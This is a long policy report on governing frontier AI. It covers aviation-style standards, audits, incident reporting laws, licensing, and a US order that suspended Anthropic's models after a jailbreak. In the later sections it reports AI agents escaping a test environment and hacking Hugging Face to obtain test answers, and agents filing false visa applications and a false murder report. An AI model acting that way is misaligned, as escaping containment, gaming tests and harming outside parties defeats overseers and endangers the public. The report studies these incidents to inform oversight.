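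Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments have less reason to stockpile advanced chips if freely available models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and core military tasks. This is more damaging to Belfield's plan, because the reward he offers for accepting inspections would then lose much of its value.

The argument depends on whether AI does spread that easily. If a few companies keep models that can do important things no public model can, such as finding software flaws that everyone else has missed, other states would still want access. Controlling those companies would also give defenders more time. Klyman and Piliero similarly think governments can use chips to limit who builds the most advanced models, but that preventing the misuse or spread of a finished model is nearly impossible.

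### The exception for superintelligence

Horowitz and Kahn concede that a breakthrough in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could give its creator a lasting advantage. AI would then resemble nuclear weapons, because simply having it would be decisive. But they argue that superintelligence is an ambiguous and unproven concept, and that AI has strategic value long before that point.

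This concession makes control more desirable, but not necessarily easier. Control would be feasible only if superintelligence needed the largest clusters, at least at first, and inspectors reached those clusters in time.

Other critics of non-proliferation make similar exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't expect superintelligence, say in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that non-proliferation would be appealing, and possibly necessary, for anyone who does. Toner limits her argument to misuse and leaves out the danger that people lose control of AI systems. Many supporters of an agency worry mostly about that danger, so the two sides are partly arguing about different risks.

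### Working through existing institutions

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that governments should update their existing rules instead of spending years on a new agency, because those rules already cover most of the activities in which people will use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. The models they suggest are the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the UN's aviation and telecommunications bodies, and the Law of the Sea convention.

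The FDA is an awkward model for critics of access controls, because it keeps new drugs off the American market until it approves them. Afina and Lewis also recommend it, for its staged product launches, audits and risk assessments. The FDA can block sales without controlling a rare ingredient, because drug companies need American customers. An AI regulator could likewise deny market access to companies that want to do business legally, but that wouldn't stop someone from running a downloaded model in private.

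Klyman and Piliero propose that governments restrict behaviour when they can't contain a technology. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents pledged not to use cyber operations to steal intellectual property, although neither could take away the other's ability to do so. An American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea restrained dangerous manoeuvres and required advance notice of them, and a similar agreement could require notice of large training runs. Such agreements bind governments but do little about criminals or terrorists, so some critics would instead help likely targets prepare for attacks.

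### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Toner turns this into a question of timing. She was responding to a non-proliferation plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that would track chips, lock down model weights and add technical safeguards against misuse. She agrees that AI could help terrorists to carry out catastrophic attacks, but thinks that trying to deny them a fixed capability forever would be both ineffective and harmful to freedom. She proposes using what she calls an adaptation buffer, which in simplified form is:

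adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date when experts can see the capability coming

Defenders have to finish their work within this period. To prepare for cyberattacks, they could train the operators of power and water systems, build the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover. To prepare for biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, get ready to make vaccines quickly, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these only as examples, because she isn't an expert in either field.

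Governments can lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier or ending it later. Companies can hold back a capability for a while, and Toner supports limited delays for this reason. Better forecasts give defenders an earlier start, and she praises trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She also writes that a task that first requires a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. At that pace, this buffer would end around 2027.

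Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the term resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They think relying on non-proliferation could leave society less safe. If thousands of products depended on a few approved models, one flaw could affect them all. Computer worms once exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in a similar way. If the models' weights leaked, everyone would be unprepared. Fewer outside researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

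Critics of nuclear-style control also object that criminals would ignore licences. This objection is less convincing while training remains expensive, because a criminal who can't train a model has to get one from a company bound by the licence. It becomes more convincing as training costs fall.

Their proposals include support for a free press, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and wider use of AI by defenders. They expect most of these to help however AI develops. They are more cautious about promoting competition and open-weight releases, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control.

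### When attacks move faster than defences

The obvious danger is that attackers will exploit software flaws before defenders can fix them. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that advances in automated searches for these flaws tend to favour defenders, who can find and fix them first. In 2026 they still cited the history of such tools, which became a core part of cyber defence although anyone could download them. But they acknowledged that AI might upset the balance again, as the early internet did when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices would be at particular risk, where finding a flaw helps only if someone installs the repair.

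Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, so Kapoor and Narayanan argue for screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work regardless of where the instructions came from. But they have to catch nearly every serious attempt, because a single release could kill many people before a vaccine was ready.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. A newly discovered technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Several new threats might also arrive together. She still thinks adaptation is a better main strategy than denial, but doesn't claim it will prevent a catastrophe.

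Resilience also has a political weakness. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is one reason the US government has done so little to build resilience.

Defenders also need advance warning of new AI capabilities, and developers usually learn of them first. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluating models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. Even a strategy that assumes AI will spread therefore needs some oversight of the companies developing the most advanced models.

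## International standards enforced by national regulators

National regulators could hold AI companies to safety standards that governments have agreed on internationally. Civil aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal, writes the safety standards for international flights but can't ground a plane or fine an airline. National authorities do that, and they can also turn away airlines from countries that enforce the standards badly.

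### From an agreed standard to a banned airline

The aviation system dates from a conference in Chicago in late 1944. The United States wanted airlines to compete freely, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never fully settled the dispute, and countries still negotiate landing rights in separate deals. But the technical committees agreed on standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. Governments could take the same approach to AI, agreeing on safety standards while still competing over chips and markets.

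A standard reaches an airline in four steps:

1. ICAO's Council of 36 states adopts the standard and adds it to one of 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention. A country that departs from it has to notify ICAO.
2. Each country writes the standard into its own law and gives an authority the job of licensing pilots, approving aircraft and inspecting airlines.
3. ICAO audits the authority. The auditors ask whether it has the laws, staff and procedures to do its job, but they don't certify airlines.
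4. Other countries decide whether to let that country's airlines in.

In civil aviation, governments make the final enforcement decisions themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign authorities against the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and can bar a country's airlines if its authority fails, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

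In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. Because the restriction covered every Mexican airline, even safe ones had a reason to press their government for a better regulator.

### What the audits find

ICAO's auditors work from a list of standard questions, 790 of them in the edition they used until 2025. A country's score is the share it passes:

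effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

The global average rose from 62.5% to 68.7% in the ten years to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. At that pace it would take another 50 years to reach 100%. The average combines very different scores for passing laws and enforcing them.

| Average score, end of 2024 | World | Europe and North Atlantic | West and Central Africa |
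|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 78% | 85% | 83% |
| Qualified technical staff | 63% | 67% | 61% |
| Continuing inspections | 63% | 77% | 48% |
| Resolving safety problems | 57% | 70% | 36% |

West and Central African countries have nearly caught up with Europe on legislation but score only about half as well at fixing the problems their inspectors find. An AI standards body could expect a similar gap, with many governments copying a model law but far fewer hiring people who could tell whether a developer was obeying it.

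Some of the scores are also very old. In ICAO's (2026) list of results for airport oversight in Asia and the Pacific, scores range from 0.93% in Micronesia to 100% in Singapore, but South Korea's 98% and North Korea's 84% both come from audits in 2008. ICAO has not decided whether to put a time limit on old results, though the official in charge of the audits sees a clear need to explore one, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). ICAO carried out 20 audits and related checks in 2025, and governments postponed another seven. AI changes so quickly that even a two-year-old audit might describe a regulator that had never dealt with the current models.

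Audits by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can lead to improvement. Nigeria's audit score rose from about 70% to 91% in 2026, Omobola reports in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. After ICAO found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train the country's staff. But 39 of 89 repeat audits over the past decade produced a lower score than the previous audit.

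ICAO also can't force a country to act on the worst findings. At the end of 2024, nine "significant safety concerns" remained unresolved in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe, according to ICAO (2025).

Flying is nevertheless extremely safe. ICAO counted four fatal accidents in 38 million airline flights in 2025, with 387 deaths. It partly credits its audits, along with better technology and other safety measures, but its figures can't show how much each contributed.

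Having so many weak regulators might be too dangerous with AI. An airline from a badly regulated country mostly endangers its own passengers and people near its routes, and other countries can keep it out, but they can't do the same with a stolen AI model.

### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent more accidents. Investigators don't decide who was at fault or who should pay, though courts and regulators can still do so in separate proceedings.

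This separation exists because the people who know most about an accident often have the most to lose by explaining it. A pilot who expects to be prosecuted for admitting a mistake may say nothing, leaving other pilots to repeat it. Many countries also protect pilots and mechanics who report near misses, but still allow punishment for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Investigators use common categories for what went wrong so that authorities can compare accidents across countries.

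AI developers have similar reasons not to report incidents. A company that reports its agents broke out of a test environment may face lawsuits, bad publicity and new restrictions. An independent investigator could hear the company's account in confidence and publish only what other developers need to know. Trager and colleagues also want new liability laws for AI, so the investigator would have to be separate from whoever enforces those laws.

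Accident investigation is the worst-performing part of the aviation system. Countries score an average of 56% on it, because many lack the necessary laws, money or specialists. UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities* cites figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, showing that investigators finished 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 on time, but only 19% in Africa. AI investigators would also need evidence comparable to flight recorder data. They might have little to examine unless developers had kept detailed logs of what a system did and which tools it used.

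### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would apply the aviation model to civilian AI. Their proposed International AI Organization would write minimum standards and certify countries that have adopted them and can enforce them. It wouldn't certify companies or AI models. Members would limit their trade with uncertified countries.

The paper suggests that certified countries license three things:

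- models above a compute threshold, for which it gives 10²⁴ FLOP as an example, a tenth of the EU's figure
- companies that train models above a certain size
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, whose operators would have to refuse unlicensed customers

Norland, an invented country, has one frontier developer and three large data centres. It passes the required laws but gives its regulator only six inspectors. The international auditors discover that one data centre has been renting chips to an unlicensed company without the regulator noticing. They give Norland six months to fix the problem. It doesn't, so it loses its certificate.

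Members now stop exporting advanced chips to Norland and stop buying Orrin's models, or products that rely on them. Orrin obeyed the rules but loses its foreign customers, so it lobbies the government to hire more inspectors. Norland could instead ask the international organization to inspect its companies. Trager and colleagues propose this service for countries that can't afford a capable regulator.

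Norland's response depends on which countries have joined. Suppose proper enforcement would cost it $300 million a year, and its AI companies export $2 billion of products a year. If members buy 60% of those exports, Norland would lose $1.2 billion in sales without the certificate, so it would have good reason to comply. If they buy 10%, it would lose only $200 million and might go without the certificate, unless it badly needed members' chips. The scheme therefore needs some large markets from the start.

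Members also have to carry out their threat. Governments often hesitate to punish a trading partner and hope that others will do it for them. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to write the trade restrictions into their own law before they can get a certificate. A government would then need to change its law to avoid punishing Norland. However, fewer countries might agree to join on those terms, and the arrangement could collapse if one large market left.

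#### What trade restrictions can't reach

The import ban would be much harder to enforce than a ban on an airline, whose planes have to land at an airport. A car company in a member country might design parts with Orrin's software, and customs officers couldn't tell by looking at the car. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, has a comparable problem because a certified plank looks like any other. It checks each company that handles the wood, but doing the same for every product that involved AI would be an enormous job.

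If Orrin published its weights, the ban would mostly fail. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say export rules would have to adapt.

#### Who sees the secrets

National regulators would inspect the developers, so foreign officials wouldn't need access to the most valuable technology. This makes the plan easier for the United States or China to accept than Belfield's agency, which would send international inspectors into data centres. But it also gives each country less assurance that the other is complying. An auditor can find that a regulator has good laws and plenty of staff without learning whether it overlooked a violation by a favoured company. The plan also doesn't cover military AI.

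Even setting the standards would require some secrecy. If a company discovered how to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, the compute threshold would have to fall, but explaining the change would reveal the discovery to competitors. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country could recommend a new standard without giving its full reasons, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources. They concede that other countries might find these recommendations less persuasive.

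### Blacklists for money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, works in a similar way without a treaty. It assesses countries rather than banks. Assessors examine a country's laws and judge whether its authorities achieve 11 practical outcomes, so a government can't pass just by adopting the right laws. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a grey list, and the worst go on a black list, where Iran and North Korea have been for years. Banks elsewhere become more cautious about doing business with listed countries.

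An AI body could use a list in the same way, to warn chip sellers, cloud companies and customers. It would need to name only the countries with the weakest controls, which is less work than certifying every country. But a list puts most pressure on countries that depend on foreign banks or suppliers. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which are better able to ignore a bad rating or block its publication.

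A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, cites the FATF's creation in 1989 as evidence that governments can act quickly in a crisis. The FATF published its first recommendations within about a year, but it didn't list uncooperative countries until 2000. An AI body might likewise have standards long before it could make countries follow them.

The same article describes two features of the OECD's anti-bribery convention that would suit AI. Governments approve each country's assessment by "consensus minus one", which stops a single member from blocking it. They also accept different national laws if the results are comparable. A similar rule for AI would let a country regulate it through a new agency or existing ones.

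However, most countries still lack an AI regulator to assess. The article contrasts AI with banking, where the Basel Committee works because its members are officials with roughly the same powers in their own countries. Only a few countries have an AI ministry, and the author says none of these ministries can investigate or penalise companies.

### Where AI standards stand in late 2026

The EU has gone furthest in connecting technical standards to law. Its AI Act states many duties in general terms, and European standards organisations are supposed to supply the details in "harmonised standards". Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty.

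In 2023 the European Commission asked standards organisations to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The EU has since postponed the rules that depend on the standards, to December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The standards mainly cover how organisations use AI in sensitive settings, so even if they were ready, they would leave much of the problem of governing frontier AI unsolved.

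The EU relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about ten months after work began. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Developers that sign it agree to assess four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They also agree to protect their models' weights and to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

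OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that they do.

The main worldwide standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible, how to assess risks and how to check its own performance. Outside auditors can certify the organisation, but they don't test whether its models are safe, so a certified organisation could still release an unsafe model.

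Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) reviewed earlier schemes in *AI Certification* and found that the field had neglected certificates for management processes. ISO/IEC 42001 fills that gap. They also warned that organisations often display a certificate without really changing what they do, or follow the rules without the scheme achieving its purpose. The second failure is the greater danger here, because a company can manage its work carefully and still not understand what its model might do.

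In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A federal cybersecurity centre has since asked companies how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, started a group on agent identity in July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments, and its main security committee went from eight projects on agents to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

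The heads of two leading AI developers have backed international standards that their own companies would have to follow. In the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic supported a global standards body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged Washington to lead work on shared international standards for frontier models. In September, 22 national and European leaders signed a declaration calling for common standards, mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. The American and Chinese governments, which are best placed to enforce such standards, didn't sign it.

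### Can standards keep up?

The European delay supports the complaint that standards take years. By the time committees agree on how to test a model, developers may have replaced it several times. Countries then need more time to change their laws. Even in aviation, about a third of ICAO's members lack thorough procedures for updating their rules when the standards change.

The code of practice was written much faster, partly because a small group of experts drafted it and didn't need national standards bodies to approve each clause. It also left many technical details to the companies. Cihon and colleagues recommend basing certificates on requirements that will stay useful, such as training for developers, and revising the technical ones as AI changes. For example, regulators could keep a rule that companies must protect their model weights and update the list of attacks the protection must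 withstand.

Governments don't have to wait for a complete set of standards, and Biometric Update reports that the World Bank has advised them not to. For example, a regulator can require incident reports before anyone agrees on the ideal form for them. But if each country develops its own tests, companies will have to repeat much of the same work, and governments will struggle to compare the results.

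### Who writes the standards

AI companies employ many of the people who know enough to write a useful standard, and they can afford to send them to meetings for years. They also have an interest in standards that match what they already do. Amodei and Hassabis may well be right that a global body is needed, but rules that suit their companies could put smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

Trager and colleagues describe industry capture as a constant concern and point to ways of limiting it. The Forest Stewardship Council divides its members into environmental, social and economic groups with equal votes. The ITU gives governments a direct role. At its security committee's June 2026 meeting, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from World Bank client countries, most of them poorer countries without a frontier developer. Their presence makes the process fairer, but it doesn't give them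 the companies' technical knowledge or access to models.

Aviation shows that capture can also happen after the standards are in place. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of its safety assessment of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's approval. If the American or Chinese AI regulator depended on developers in the same way, a certificate for the whole country could spread one regulator's mistake around the world.

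### Specifying a safe model

The most difficult objection is that nobody knows what a standard for a safe frontier model should contain. Aircraft designers use a rule of thumb that failures that would destroy a large plane should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate this rate because they know how often individual parts fail and how the failures combine. A language model has no comparable parts, and its most dangerous behaviour may appear only when someone deliberately looks for it.

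The code of practice requires developers to decide what level of risk is acceptable and explain why, but it doesn't set a common limit. Two companies could therefore follow it carefully, find the same danger in their models and reach different decisions about release. Trager and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on governments first reaching enough agreement about minimum standards.

Standards can still cover the conditions in which a model operates. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A configuration error also let Anthropic's models reach outside systems. A standard could require developers to isolate test machines, check their network settings, limit which passwords an agent can use and keep a way to shut it down. Engineers can verify all of these measures without knowing everything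 the model can do.

Such rules would prevent some accidents but wouldn't show that a model was safe to release. They also have no force of their own, so governments still have to decide which companies must follow them, who will inspect those companies and what happens to a company that refuses.

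## National licensing, audits and powers to stop a model

National governments have chosen very different levels of control over AI developers. The mildest laws require developers to publish information about their models. Others also require them to report accidents or allow outside audits. Stronger laws let officials stop a model already in use. The strictest approach is licensing, which bars developers from releasing or even training a model without official approval.

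### Publishing plans and reporting accidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those that also earn more than $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published plan. But no official has to approve the plan, so a company can satisfy the law by publishing a weak plan and following it.

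New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and covers much the same companies, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

An event can qualify in four ways. Three require actual harm, ranging from a single injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

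The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 may not meet that definition. OpenAI had switched off some safety filters to measure how well two of its models could attack computers. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Arnold and Llerena think it is unclear whether this counts as deception, since the agents may just have used every means they could find. They think the requirement of greater catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

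A developer may also not know yet whether an incident meets the definition. Finding out whether a model was being deceptive can take a long investigation, which a report is supposed to help start. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or failed safeguards, even in models that only their own staff use. A company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and the details later. They also want minimum testing requirements, because otherwise a company could avoid reporting problems by not testing for them.

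The EU AI Act reaches further, putting extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this group. The companies must notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents to regulators. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) contrasts this reporting duty with the situation in the US, where Congress has passed no such law. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

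#### The federal demand of October 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

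The White House showed companies the resulting framework in early August but didn't let them copy it, Axios reported. The framework contained no process for reporting incidents publicly. One source told Axios the government was more or less relying on companies to know when they were making a new frontier model.

In October the administration took a harder line. Anthropic had disclosed that its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests, and sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, responded that notifying the authorities and repairing the damage was mandatory and a critical national security duty, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* ("AI incident: model sent false visa applications and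 reported a fictitious killing"). The task force didn't specify any penalties, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that it was unclear how anyone would monitor compliance.

The demand probably had no legal force. Congress hadn't passed a law on reporting AI incidents, and a task force can't impose a legal duty on private companies by announcing one. The task force's formal job was to recommend improvements under existing authorities within 120 days, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). About a week after the statement, its head, Jay Clayton, was still considering mandatory reporting and described his approach as building on the voluntary White House accord, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). But developers had a good reason to comply, because the government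 had recently taken two models away from one of them.

### Letting auditors in

A government that relies on published plans and incident reports learns only what developers choose to look for and write down. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would add independent checks. The bill grew out of a draft that would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

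An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own plan can't do much about a bad plan. The FRONTIER Act therefore makes adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk the standard for both developers and their auditors, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification. The government would license competing auditors and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable.

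Competition might produce better tests, but it could also reward leniency if developers choose and pay their own auditors. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. Losing a licence is a serious threat to an auditor, but a regulator may not discover a bad audit until the model has caused harm.

Anthropic has privately sent members of Congress a draft bill with a similar system. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report certain imminent dangers to it within 72 hours. The government would then be warned even if the developer wanted to keep quiet.

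### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Warnings are of limited use unless a government can act on them. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market. The United States has no law written for that purpose, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved much the same result with export controls.

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. It also supplied Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a smaller group of customers. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None found a general way to bypass them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly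 gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* reports that a source told Axios the government had approved the release.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. They used it to identify software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to withdraw the models because of a threat to national security. A letter from the Commerce Department, which arrived at 5.21 pm, prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without a licence.

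The letter threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

#### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

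Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

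Both accounts could be partly true. A technique that found minor flaws in a demonstration might find worse ones when a skilled attacker uses it. But in its own tests, Anthropic reproduced the results with two less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the government left those models on the market. If the danger was the ability shown in the demonstration, removing Fable did little to reduce it.

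On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time. It also promised to work with the government on standards for future releases and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the exact terms are secret and that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls, with no stated criteria for doing so and no process for a hearing or appeal.

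#### Was it legal?

The department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

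It is doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the weights or code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't necessarily a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

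The department's best reply is that a foreign company could train a copy of a model on its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, but the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export. The order was easier to justify for any foreign employees who handled the weights directly.

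The letter applied to foreigners from every country, even though it relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, including Russia and China. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to the department asking for its evidence, whether it had followed the public notice process for controlling a new technology, and whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

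#### A licence without a licensing law

Ten days before the letter, Trump's executive order had stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Ropes & Gray (2026) notes. Anthropic then needed a licence anyway, even though it had taken part in testing before the release.

The threat of another such order could also influence companies that never receive one. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Companies may not treat such a request as entirely voluntary after seeing a competitor lose its newest product in an afternoon.

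The episode shows that a government can stop a hosted model within hours. That speed would be valuable if someone were about to use a model to attack a hospital network. But the shutdown also cut off organisations that were using the model to defend their own systems, including some in allied countries. The shutdown worked only because neither model was open-weight.

### Bills that would set limits on a shutdown

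Congress is considering several ways to openly give officials the power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", including one its developer uses only internally, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Fathom, which otherwise supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

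The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. They would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is only about 15% of daily revenue.

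Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have applied to that incident. It covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model. To be covered, a system must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would exclude a new model for at least its first few months, when an off switch may matter most.

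Anthropic's draft would make a shutdown much harder to order. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

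The June order would probably have failed this test if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed. A company that has just lost two models to a sudden order has an obvious interest in requiring a judge to approve the next one. But the requirement would also protect its competitors and force officials to show a judge their evidence. A judge may need days to understand a technical dispute, though, while an attack is already under way. A law could allow a brief emergency suspension that expired unless a court extended it.

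### Permission before release

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that frontier AI is hard to regulate after the fact because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are difficult to make reliable, and a model's abilities can spread quickly. A fine may come too late if criminals have already downloaded the weights. The paper therefore proposes safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and enforcement, which could include requiring a licence to release a frontier model and possibly to train one.

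China already requires something close to a licence for generative AI services offered to the public. Since 2023, companies whose services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under technical guidance from 2024, a model has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it shouldn't answer. The regulator can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

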